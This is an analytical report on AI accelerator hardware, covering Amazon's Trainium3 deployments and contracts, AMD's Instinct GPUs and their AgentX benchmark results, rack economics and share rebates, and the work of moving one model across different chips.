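Trainium3 accepts four-bit numbers but processes them no faster than eight-bit ones, whereas Nvidia's Blackwell chips process them faster. Four-bit parameters still help decode because they halve the amount of data the chip has to fetch, but they help prefill much less.

Amazon sells these chips in groups called UltraServers. The largest spans two liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips each and peaks at 362 petaflops at eight-bit precision (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). Its combined memory bandwidth is around 710 terabytes a second, compared with 576 terabytes a second for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, which has half as many chips.

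Trainium2 linked its 64 chips in a torus network, as Google's TPUs do, and this slowed down mixture-of-experts models. Trainium3 uses switches instead, but the first ones have few ports, so data can need up to four hops to cross the 144-chip system. The cables between the two racks also carry less than a tenth of the bandwidth available inside one. Engineers therefore have to plan which parts of a model go in which rack.

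Patel and colleagues expected most of 2026's Trainium3 chips to go into a simpler, air-cooled 64-chip system. They judged this system sufficient for models of two to three trillion parameters and thought the larger system was worth having for models above four trillion.

### What is running and what is only signed

Anthropic trains and serves Claude on Trainium2 at a large scale. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues counted three nearly finished AWS campuses for Anthropic with over 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, but thought the campuses were earning little because of problems assembling the systems. Amazon said that by December the two companies had connected more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier, a computing cluster built for Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude.

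A million Trainium2 chips amount to roughly 640,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of Epoch AI's figure for Google's TPUs. That unit undervalues Trainium2, which is designed around memory bandwidth.

Chen and Patel (2026) write in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic runs production inference and reinforcement-learning rollouts on both Trainium2 and Trainium3. It is less clear how many Trainium3 chips Anthropic has. The April agreement promised nearly a gigawatt of new Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026.

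That gigawatt is a small part of what Anthropic signed for. It committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity, on chips from Trainium2 to Trainium4. The obligation looks firm. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as Amazon delivers. (It owes Google slightly more, $121.3 billion.)

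OpenAI's Trainium contract is further from use. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion with AWS over eight years, in a deal that includes about 2 gigawatts of Trainium3 and Trainium4 capacity (OpenAI, 2026). Trainium4 deliveries don't start until 2027. In 2025, OpenAI described the companies' earlier $38 billion agreement as being for Nvidia GPUs, so it shouldn't be counted as demand for Trainium.

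Amazon is also an investor in both customers, so neither contract is a clean market test. It agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of that subject to conditions. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, then added $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow. A customer that receives money from its supplier has reasons to buy other than the quality of the chip. Still, Anthropic has other suppliers and needs its models to be competitive, so it is unlikely to run a million chips that serve it badly.

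The contracts also make poor evidence on price. Burke (2026), in *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain*, divides Anthropic's $100 billion by 5 gigawatts and calls the result, $20 billion per gigawatt, competitive with the $40–50 billion that a frontier data centre costs. But the $100 billion is a minimum and the 5 gigawatts a maximum, and a payment for cloud services isn't the same thing as a construction cost. The same division gives $50 billion per gigawatt for OpenAI, over a shorter period and for two of the same generations of chip. A gap that wide probably reflects what else the contracts cover and when the capacity arrives. (Burke's employer, Futurum, discloses that it works with many technology companies, including some in the article.)

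### Is it half the price?

When it launched Trainium3, Amazon wrote that customers including Anthropic were cutting training costs by up to 50% "compared to alternatives", but it did not name the alternatives. The 50% figure is a best case, and a saving over an old GPU at full rental price would be much less significant than the same saving over a GB200 at a negotiated price.

Support for the claim comes from customers' own accounts, which AWS collects on its website. Karakuri, a Japanese company, reports that it cut the cost of training its language model by over 50%. Decart, which makes real-time video models, reports twice the cost efficiency of "top GPUs" in early testing. Both may well be right about their own work, but neither account gives the GPU model, the prices or the settings, and neither company was training a leading language model. Amazon's more detailed figures, such as three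 times the throughput per chip on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, compare Trainium3 with Trainium2, so they don't show how Trainium compares with Nvidia's chips.

The first outside benchmark of Trainium3 appeared on 27 November 2026, when SemiAnalysis added the chip to InferenceX. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed AgentX's recorded coding-agent sessions on the 64-chip air-cooled system, using the open serving engine vLLM. At every speed per user, Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar of total cost of ownership (TCO) than the GB300, the strongest Blackwell system, and every other accelerator tested except Nvidia's new Vera Rubin.

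The result is much better than sceptics of the chip had reason to expect, and it came from a standard engine that anyone can use. Coding agents also suit the design because their software reuses most of the input from its cache, leaving relatively little prefill. Chen and colleagues found more support for the design in small tests of individual parts of the chip, where Trainium3 reached its peak memory bandwidth even when moving data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs could not do.

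In the InferenceX tests, users still waited too long for the first token. AWS engineers explained the chip to the testers and helped validate the experiments, which is normal for InferenceX but means the settings were chosen with expert help. AWS customers pay rent, which includes Amazon's margin, rather than the total cost of ownership. The benchmark also covers only serving, so the 50% claim about training still lacks an independent test.

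### Anthropic is not an ordinary buyer

Trainium can be cheap for Anthropic but expensive for another company, because Anthropic writes its own software for the chip. It serves Claude with its own inference engine, and its engineers write all their kernels in NKI, Amazon's low-level language for programming Trainium.

Amazon's own figures suggest how much hand-written kernels improve training efficiency. Patel and colleagues report that, at launch, AWS claimed a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 20–30% for mixture-of-experts models run through the standard PyTorch compiler, and over 40% with hand-written kernels. For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, it claimed 43% with the compiler and about 60% with hand-written kernels.

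If Trainium halves the cost of a training run for a team that reaches 40% utilisation, a team that reaches 25% would save only 20%, because it needs 1.6 times as many chip-hours for the same run. Extra debugging or delays would reduce that saving further, and in an organisation with a small training budget, the cost of one kernel engineer could easily use up the rest.

Anthropic's success shows that Trainium is good enough to train and serve a leading model. It is also evidence that Amazon can build and operate the chips in very large numbers. It is much weaker evidence of how much effort an ordinary company would need to use them, particularly one that experiments with new model designs and so keeps needing new kernels.

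Burke writes that Claude accounts for the majority of all Trainium capacity, so other customers also have less supply to share. Many of them use the chip only indirectly, paying per token for models on Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, which already runs some production work on Trainium3. Amazon handles the software for these customers, and the price they care about is what Bedrock charges them.

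### Neuron's progress and gaps

Amazon's software stack, Neuron, has developed much like Google's. Amazon has replaced PyTorch/XLA with TorchNeuron, its counterpart to Google's TorchTPU. In principle, developers can now change "cuda" to "neuron" and keep most of their other code.

Amazon is also opening the code to outsiders in two phases. It started with TorchNeuron, the NKI compiler, and the libraries of kernels and communication routines. The compiler that optimises whole models and the software for JAX, Google's framework, will follow. Patel and colleagues see this as an attempt to attract outside contributors, because they attribute much of CUDA's strength to the millions of developers who build on it rather than to Nvidia's own engineers.

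A dominant customer can shape which software features Amazon builds first. Each Trainium3 has eight cores, and at launch Neuron presented every chip to the programmer as at least four separate devices, with no more than 36 gigabytes of memory each. Expert kernel engineers like this arrangement because it lets them control how data moves between cores. Researchers generally want one device with all 144 gigabytes, so that they can test a small model without splitting it up. Nvidia's much older H100 gives them 80 gigabytes on one device. Amazon put off the single-device mode until mid-2026 because it was a low priority for Anthropic and Bedrock.

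By October 2026 the software had improved a lot. Chen and Patel spent a couple of weeks training models on Trainium3 and enjoyed it, apart from a couple of bugs. They prefer Amazon's profiler, a tool that shows what each part of the chip is doing over time, to Nvidia's and AMD's. But they call the stack "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". They explain that a serving team can tune one model and run it for months, whereas researchers try many designs and need a far wider range of operations to work.

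AWS still uses Nvidia technology alongside its own chips. It adopted an Nvidia library for transferring the KV cache so that an operator can run prefill on Nvidia GPUs and decode on Trainium, using each chip for the stage it handles best. Many AWS customers also still want GPUs. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes AWS head Matt Garman on plans to install 2 million more of them over two years.

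### Amazon's next chips

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip for decode. The second chip keeps its data in SRAM, which is memory on the processor itself. SRAM is faster than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but holds much less, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports Amazon's figures for Ergo, the company's new open model. Ergo generates 400 output tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and peaks at 2,200 with the SRAM chip. That speed would help coding agents, but these figures don't measure cost per token. The system is in limited preview.

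Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. Amazon now projects that it will have ten times Trainium3's computing performance, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). A year earlier, Amazon was aiming for at least six times the FP4 performance and four times the bandwidth. If the new projection holds, Trainium4 will have half as much bandwidth relative to its computing performance as Trainium3, making it less specialised. Amazon also designed Trainium4 to work with Nvidia's NVLink connections, so some Trainium4 systems will depend on Nvidia technology.

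Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside companies in 2027, which would let buyers get the chips without going through AWS.

### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Other large companies that design their own accelerators are some way behind. Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in 2023, and the successor, Maia 200, reached mass production later than planned. Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026 and said it would serve OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time. Meta built its early MTIA chips mainly to rank posts and advertisements, a much lighter job than serving a leading language model. It has since put Google's TPUs in its own data centres, which suggests MTIA does not yet cover its needs.

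The newest in-house chip is OpenAI's Jalapeño, an inference-only processor that OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled in June 2026. They took nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, the point at which the finished design goes to the factory, and OpenAI credits its own models with speeding up the work. In early tests, OpenAI found performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art". Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports gains in efficiency and throughput over Blackwell. The chip is already on InferenceX, so outsiders can check such claims. Large-scale deployment, with partners such as Microsoft, is due to start at the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026).

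Reaching tape-out in nine months is very fast, but tape-out is an early milestone. Amazon had produced two generations of AI accelerator before Trainium2 and still ran into trouble. Patel and colleagues write that its design partner Marvell took far too long and struggled with the layer that connects the chip to its memory, until another firm, Alchip, stepped in. The assembly problems of 2025 followed, and Trainium3 then took almost a year from its release to achieve its first strong result on an outside benchmark.

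Such delays are expensive because Nvidia keeps releasing new chips. By the time Trainium3 beat the GB300 on cost, Vera Rubin was ahead of both. A company entering the market now has to pay for several generations of chips and the software for each. It also needs enough computing work of its own, or a customer like Anthropic, to keep the chips in use while it catches up.

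## AMD's Instinct GPUs

AMD, an American company that also makes processors for PCs and servers, sells its Instinct accelerators on the open market, as Nvidia does. Google and Amazon design theirs mainly for their own data centres. Instinct accelerators are GPUs, so they resemble Nvidia's chips much more closely than Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium does, and their specifications are often as good as Nvidia's or better. AMD's main difficulty has been software.

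SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X* gives the MI355X, AMD's leading AI chip before its 2026 generation, a peak of 2,516 trillion 16-bit operations a second, almost the same as each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system. The MI355X has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), one and a half times as much as a B200. SemiAnalysis puts the MI355X's total cost of ownership (TCO) at $1.50 an hour for the largest cloud companies and $2.09 for smaller ones. The lower figure is 13% less than the $1.73 an hour that the Ironwood test implies for the B200. If software used the MI355X as efficiently as it uses the B200, AMD's chip would be cheaper for most purposes.

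### Five models on AgentX

In August 2026 Quilici and colleagues replayed AgentX's 393 recorded coding-agent sessions on more than 1,000 chips, including the MI355X and Nvidia's Blackwell systems. The results varied greatly with the model and the serving engine. Most customers use vLLM or SGLang, open engines that both run on AMD's chips. AMD also has its own engine, ATOM, the counterpart to Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM.

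AMD came closest to Nvidia on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Until 21 August, an MI355X running SGLang matched a B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar, judged by the total time to complete a request. Then Nvidia and Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, improved that engine, and the B200 moved ahead. Even before the update, the B200 running SGLang and the B300 running vLLM were both ahead of the MI355X, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. AMD's chip was most competitive when it served few users at once, and fell behind under heavy load, where its extra memory should have helped.

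On GLM 5.3, another large Chinese model, both companies' chips ran SGLang, and at 150 tokens a second per user Nvidia's were up to five times cheaper per token. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* points out that even free AMD chips would have cost more to use here. To close a fivefold gap, the MI355X's published cost of $1.50 an hour would have to fall to $0.30. The chip and its share of the supporting equipment draw 2.09 kilowatts, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour electricity alone would cost $0.21 an hour, leaving $0.09 for the building, the network and everything else.

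ATOM did far better on the same model. Over part of the range, it delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, even when the rack ran TensorRT-LLM. The comparison uses an experimental measure that divides output tokens by the whole time a user waits for them. A 444-token answer that streams at 100 tokens a second after a five-second delay scores 444 ÷ (5 + 4.44), or 47 tokens a second. A slow start lowers the score heavily, so a buyer should also check the ordinary curves for speed and first-token delay.

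Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at four bits each. A server with eight B200s has only about 1,500 gigabytes of HBM, which leaves too little room for everything else, while one with eight MI355Xs has about 2,300. Operators therefore have to spread the model over several B200 servers, for instance through pipeline parallelism, which gives each server some of the layers. At first vLLM could not combine pipeline parallelism with speculative decoding, so the B200 performed badly and the MI355X beat it. In the first week, AMD's kernels also handled short prompts but failed on long sessions. With ATOM, the MI355X later delivered more performance per dollar than even the GB300 NVL72 running vLLM, for requests that took 40 to 60 seconds in total.

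AMD's worst result came on Qwen3.5, with both companies' chips again running SGLang. At 90 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's performance was more than 20 times better. The AMD system was probably near its maximum speed, so very few users could share each chip. The ratio therefore does not mean that the MI355X is 20 times worse at running Qwen3.5 in general. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* reports that, with about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request, the chip's peak throughput on this model rose from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens a second between February and May 2026. The gain came from new kernels and a better division of the model among chips.

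Tuning for short requests may do little for long ones. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that in July, with the help of ATOM, AMD's chips had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on MiniMax M3. A month later, Nvidia won easily on the same model in AgentX's long sessions. Quilici and colleagues blame AMD's engineering managers, who they say rewarded staff for tuning short, single requests and ignored long conversations.

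### A fast engine that few customers use

Most of AMD's wins came from ATOM, but few AMD customers would get those costs in practice. Quilici and colleagues write that most AI laboratories don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks too many features. The one exception they mention is a small advertising business at Alibaba, and Alibaba's Qwen team doesn't use it. AMD built ATOM for single requests and had to rework much of it for long sessions. In July it still lacked tool parsing, which coding agents need to turn a model's output into commands for other programs.

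To get ATOM's lower cost per token, a company that already runs vLLM on Nvidia's chips would have to maintain a second engine, retest its models and give up some features. No estimate of hourly TCO includes that work. For most buyers, then, the relevant cost per token on an MI355X is its cost with vLLM or SGLang. Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, has the same drawbacks, but they matter less for Nvidia because its chips had about the same throughput on MiniMax M3 with vLLM.

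ATOM's results still show that an MI355X can beat a Blackwell system on a leading model when the software suits it. AMD can also move many of the improvements into the open engines, vLLM and SGLang, because ATOM's fast kernels come largely from AITER, a library that those engines can also call. A laboratory with its own engine needs neither ATOM nor the open engines. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal serving software running on AMD chips, though running it cheaply takes further work.

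### Optimisations that break each other

Shan and colleagues trace much of AMD's trouble to what they call a composability problem. Disaggregated serving, four-bit numbers and new ways of dividing a model among chips each worked alone on AMD hardware, but the software broke when engineers combined several of them.

Such failures happen because each optimisation changes where data sits or when it moves, while the others may rely on the old arrangement. Quilici and colleagues describe one that can happen on any vendor's chips. It involved LMCache, a program that saves the KV cache to a server's main memory. To handle very long conversations, several GPUs can share one cache, with each holding every second or every fourth piece. LMCache saved the pieces from one GPU as if they were the whole conversation. The server didn't crash, but it couldn't find the saved caches for later requests and had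 to recompute them. Engineers fixed this by gathering the pieces before saving.

Five optimisations that an operator can switch on or off give 32 combinations, and engineers have to check them again for each model and number format. By July many combinations worked on AMD's chips, but not dependably. One configuration for a Kimi model caused a memory fault. Another, spread over 16 chips, ran only without graph capture, a standard feature that launches a long series of kernels with a single command.

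The most valuable of these optimisations for large models is probably wide expert parallelism, which spreads a mixture-of-experts model's experts over many chips. DeepSeek-R1, a model from 2025, has 256 experts in each such layer and sends each token to eight of them. With eight chips, each chip holds 32 experts. If each chip is serving 64 requests, the group processes 512 tokens at a time, and each expert receives 16 of them on average. With 64 chips, each chip holds four experts, the group processes 4,096 tokens, and each expert receives 128. Each time a chip fetches an expert's parameters from memory, it uses them for eight times as many tokens. It also has more memory free for the KV cache. Nvidia reports that spreading a similar model over 16 or 32 chips instead of four or eight raised output per chip by up to 2.28 times.

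The MI355X has a disadvantage here that better software can't remove. Its fast links join only eight chips, giving each 538 gigabytes a second. Data going beyond that group travels over a network connection of 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 chips with fast links. AMD's software also came late. Its first public recipe for combining wide expert parallelism with disaggregated serving appeared in January 2026. According to Shan and colleagues' timeline, that was about two years after such recipes appeared for Nvidia's chips. In the August tests, disaggregating DeepSeek V4 Pro across MI355X servers raised throughput only slightly under heavy load, and users waited much longer for the first token.

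AMD's engineers say they don't have enough chips to find these faults themselves. Testing a distributed system takes several servers at a time, and engineers who work with AI agents need even more because every agent has to test its code on real hardware. In July, AMD was adding 2,000 MI355Xs for its developers and planned to add 6,000 more chips later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD would still have less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable development capacity after these additions. AMD also took clusters away from the team working on vLLM in July, and its progress on automated tests reversed.

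### The missing copy function

When running MiniMax M3, the MI355X could not make good use of one tier of memory because ROCm, AMD's software stack, lacked a single function.

A coding agent often pauses while it runs a program, but its KV cache still takes up HBM. The server can copy the cache to its much larger main memory and bring it back when the agent continues. For long conversations, this is much faster than recomputing the cache. In one test with ATOM, reloading the cache for 32,000 tokens took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took 2.5 seconds. In the tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B200 server with 196 sessions had the cache for 73% of its input in HBM and for almost 20% more in main memory. Without main memory, it would have had to compute about 27% of the input instead of 7%.

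An engine stores a cache as many small blocks, often scattered through memory. Each copy takes some time to start, however small the block, so it is faster to give the GPU a whole list of blocks in one command. ROCm only gained a function for this, hipMemcpyBatchAsync, in version 7.14. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* explains that before then, vLLM had to copy the blocks one at a time on AMD's chips. This was so slow that none of AMD's best results on MiniMax M3 used main memory, whereas all of Nvidia's best results with more than 20 simultaneous sessions did.

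This gap was easy to close, and AMD has closed it. But older benchmarks would never have revealed it, because they sent one random prompt and then discarded the cache. AMD may well find similar gaps as its customers' work changes.

### Helios and Vera Rubin

In July 2026 AMD launched the MI455X and Helios, a rack that joins 72 of them. The chips communicate through switches at 1.8 terabytes a second each way, over three times the speed of the MI355X's links, so Helios removes AMD's main hardware handicap in serving large mixture-of-experts models. Its direct rival is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. Shan and colleagues give these figures:

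| | Helios (MI455X) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in a rack | 72 | 72 |
| Memory per chip | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second per chip | 20,000 trillion | 17,500 trillion |

The racks hold the same number of chips, but AMD's chip leads on the other three measures, most clearly on memory capacity. AMD needs much more silicon than Nvidia for its lead in arithmetic. Shan and colleagues attribute the need for extra silicon to Nvidia's better circuit design.

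AMD (2026) claims that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin. At launch, AMD had calculated this figure rather than measured it. It estimated the speed of both racks on Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model, and divided by its own projected hourly prices. It also assumed 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens per request, a ratio of four to one. In AgentX, the median request has a ratio of about 320 to one, and nearly all of its input tokens are already in the cache. Helios could therefore deliver 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin on AMD's workload but fewer for coding agents.

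In November, AMD published a test result for an MI455X in a Helios rack. The chip processed 21,333 tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1, according to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026). That is 30% more than Nvidia's latest published result for Vera Rubin, which works out at about 16,400. AMD ran the test itself, following the offline method of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. In an offline test, all requests are available from the start, so the result measures bulk throughput but not how well the chip serves waiting users at a given speed. It also leaves out cost, but it is evidence that the chip's specifications translate into performance on an actual model. SemiAnalysis planned to add the MI455X to InferenceX before the end of 2026, which would allow a comparison at equal speed and cost.

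The software may take longer. The MI455X uses a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD's engineers have to write new kernels for it while they keep testing the old ones. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, stays close to Blackwell. In July, Shan and colleagues found that most parts of AMD's software stack had basic support for the new chip, but none had working wide expert parallelism. AMD had hoped to have nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang running on the MI455X by its launch event, but postponed them to October.

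### Why the racks are slow to build

Signals fade as they travel through copper. The circuits that send data out of the MI455X are weak enough that up to 85% of the links between its chips and the switches need retimers, small chips that clean up a signal and send it on. Shan and colleagues count more than 550 retimers in each rack. The retimers add to the rack's cost and power consumption, and technicians have to tune them when starting up a new rack. Nvidia's racks use plain copper for the corresponding links.

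Helios also has many internal cables. The switch trays alone contain 1,728, any of which can fail during assembly. AMD took this approach from Nvidia's GB200, where the cables had caused serious problems. Nvidia removed the cables inside Vera Rubin's trays, but announced the change too late for AMD to redesign Helios. AMD has no switches of its own and buys them from Broadcom, so the two companies have to fix link faults together.

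Memory is scarce too. AMD dropped a plan to give each chip up to a terabyte of slower memory beside its HBM, probably because of the shortage. In November it announced the MI450X, a version of the MI455X with the same speed but 288 gigabytes of HBM instead of 432. That is enough for many models, but the MI450X lacks the extra memory that is the MI455X's clearest advantage over Rubin.

### A rebate larger than the price

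AMD has promised its own shares to OpenAI and Meta if they buy enough of its chips. Shan and colleagues estimate that at $600 a share, the price at which the last shares become available, this rebate would be worth close to 105% of what the customer pays.

A rebate paid in shares can exceed the purchase price because AMD fixes the number of shares in advance, and their value rises with its share price. Suppose a customer buys racks for $40 billion and earns the right to 70 million AMD shares for almost nothing. At $200 a share, they are worth at most $14 billion, a 35% discount. At $600, they are worth up to $42 billion, $2 billion more than the customer paid for the racks. AMD still receives $40 billion in cash, but its other shareholders bear the cost of the rebate because they own a smaller part of the company.

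Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, reports a price of $5–5.5 million for a Helios rack, or roughly $73,000 for each of its 72 chips. Spread over four years, this comes to about $2.08 per chip-hour before financing, electricity and housing. A customer with the full 105% rebate would instead gain 10 cents per chip-hour. Shan and colleagues describe the cost per million tokens as "practically negative", which seems slightly too strong. Even an MI355X uses about 21 cents of electricity an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, so the 10 cents would cover less than half the power bill. But the rebate would make Helios far cheaper for OpenAI than anything it could buy from Nvidia at a normal price.

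A company or government that buys Helios without receiving shares still pays the $2.08. AMD can't offer everyone the same deal, because issuing new shares reduces the value of existing ones. The discount is uncertain even for OpenAI and Meta, because they must buy the chips first, the share price may never reach $600, and a customer that sells tens of millions of shares at once may push the price down. The effect of these promises on AMD's accounts was a main topic of its November earnings call, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍 明年收入占比将破80%* (2026).

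The rebates also make the orders weaker evidence that the chips are good, because a customer might accept a mediocre chip if the rebate exceeded its price. But it would not accept a useless one, since AMD's chips take up data-centre power and space that could have gone to Nvidia's.

### Orders and deliveries

OpenAI agreed in 2025 to take 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several years, starting in the second half of 2026. Anthropic has announced 2 gigawatts. It already has TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, so it can compare AMD's chips with all the main alternatives, and its order is perhaps the best endorsement AMD has. (Shan and colleagues mention a share-based discount for Anthropic too, but their 105% figure is for OpenAI and Meta.)

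Microsoft stopped buying AMD's GPUs after the MI300X, released in 2023, because of unreliable memory and poor software. It skipped the next two generations but now plans to install Helios. Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of Microsoft's racks, so the two companies' orders may not represent separate demand.

Most of Meta's order is for a custom MI455X that its engineers chose for recommending posts and advertisements, so it provides little evidence of how well AMD's chips run leading language models. The custom version has half the computing dies and half as many stacks of HBM, each two-thirds as high, which leaves 144 gigabytes instead of 432. Shan and colleagues report that TBD Lab, which builds Meta's most advanced models, had no say in the decision and doesn't want the chip. They think the lab would find the standard version competitive with Vera Rubin.

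AMD has only just begun deliveries. SemiAnalysis had forecast that large deployments of the MI455X would come almost a year late, which AMD denied, according to Wccftech's *the race for the best ai infrastructure heats up*. A summary on the forum SemiWiki says the forecast was for low volume in late 2026 and real production in 2027. In July AMD announced that Helios was in full production and would ship by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). By early November, racks had reached five large AI companies, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expected deployments to rise markedly before the end of the year (新浪网's *AMD苏姿丰：Helios机架已落地五大AI巨头 第四季度将启动交付放量* (2026)). Meta was still testing early systems. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* still described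 shipments by the server maker HPE as upcoming. AMD did deliver racks in 2026, but the forecast of low volume looks about right so far.

AMD's finances give a rough idea of the scale. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports third-quarter data-centre sales of $8.5 billion, but these include ordinary server processors. The company's forecast is more useful. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) gives total revenue of $13.4 billion in the third quarter and expected revenue of $17 billion in the fourth. If the whole $3.6 billion increase came from Helios racks at the reported price, it would equal sales of about 700 racks, or 50,000 chips.

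By peak 8-bit speed, one MI455X equals roughly ten H100s. Fifty thousand of them would equal about half a million H100s, or 25% of Epoch AI's figure for Google's TPUs in the third quarter. They would need somewhat more than 100 megawatts, a small part of the 8 gigawatts that OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because AMD's sales of server processors are also growing and some of the price of each rack goes to other companies.

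### Training on AMD's chips

AMD also sells Helios as a system for training, but no developer is publicly known to have trained a leading model on AMD's chips. Almost all the evidence that they can handle such models comes from serving. Google's accelerators have been used to train Gemini, and Amazon's to train Claude.

The MI355X's eight-chip scale-up domain is a handicap for large training runs, and Helios should reduce that handicap. In July, though, PyTorch's support for the MI455X still lacked some of the most important operations. Attention was available only as a preview, and 8-bit grouped matrix multiplication, which lets a chip process several experts' work together, did not run. Engineers may have fixed both since then. A buyer estimating the cost of a training run on Helios would still have to guess the chip's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) and the time lost to failures. Each rack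 has more than 550 retimers, so the time lost to failures may matter as much as MFU.

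## Running one model on several kinds of chip

Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and it is adding AMD's Instinct GPUs. AMD announced in July 2026 that Anthropic already used the MI355X and would begin installing its first gigawatt of the newer MI455X in the first half of 2027. AMD also promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so this order is no better a test of market demand than Anthropic's deal with Amazon. Anthropic still buys a lot of Nvidia capacity, including more than 220,000 GPUs at one data centre, Colossus 1, under a deal in May (Converge Digest, 2026).

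Using several suppliers gives Anthropic more capacity in more places and lets it run each job on the chip that suits it. But its engineers have to keep several versions of the serving software working and make sure they all give equally good answers.

### What engineers have to rebuild

A model's parameters are numbers that move to a new chip with little or no change. Most of the work is in adapting the software that uses them to produce answers.

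Engineers moving a model to a different chip usually start with its kernels, the programs that divide calculations into pieces to fit a particular chip's circuits. For example, AMD's MI355X runs threads in groups of 64, while Nvidia's GPUs use groups of 32, so a kernel designed for Nvidia can leave half of each AMD group idle. Triton, a programming language for kernels, lets engineers compile the same code for several vendors' chips, but code that is fast on one may be slow on another.

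The layout of data in memory also has to suit the chip. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a set of kernel tests from Huawei, reports that the Ascend 910B2 moves data fastest when each row fills a multiple of 512 bytes, which is enough for 256 numbers of 16 bits each. A row of 1,009 numbers still gives correct results, but the chip has to split it into slower transfers.

Communication between chips can fail even when every kernel is correct. SemiAnalysis describes a case with MiniMax-M3, whose KV cache has four parts, called heads. Engineers ran prefill on four chips, with one head on each, and decode on eight, so two decode chips held a copy of each head. A safety check in the transfer software required the piece on each chip to halve when the number of chips doubled. The pieces stayed the same size, so the check rejected the transfer and the decode chips received no cache. The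 server still produced text, but it scored 0 on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

Number formats cause subtler problems. Two FP8 encodings share a name, and Nvidia's and AMD's usual four-bit formats differ in how they scale numbers. Both store each number as one of a few values, such as 3, 4 or 6, multiplied by a scaling factor that a group of numbers shares. On AMD's MI355X, a group has 32 numbers and its factor must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses groups of 16 and finer factors. If the largest number in a group is 7, the MI355X has to store it as 6 or 8, while NVFP4 can store it as 6.75. Shan and colleagues write that NVFP4 is becoming the default for models released in four bits, so anyone moving such a model to an MI355X has to convert it and check its quality again. The MI455X supports NVFP4 directly.

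Finally, engineers have to decide how closely results from different chips must match. Chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the results of two correct kernels seldom match exactly. Gao and colleagues allow an average error of about 0.1% in the common 16-bit format FP16 and 0.8% in another, BF16. Small errors can build up over many layers, so engineers need to test the whole model as well as each kernel.

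### Anthropic's three faults

In August and September 2025, some Claude users complained that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three faults that overlapped in time.

One fault, unrelated to the type of chip, began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. After engineers changed how they balanced the load, it affected 16% in the worst hour.

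The other two arose on TPUs. On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

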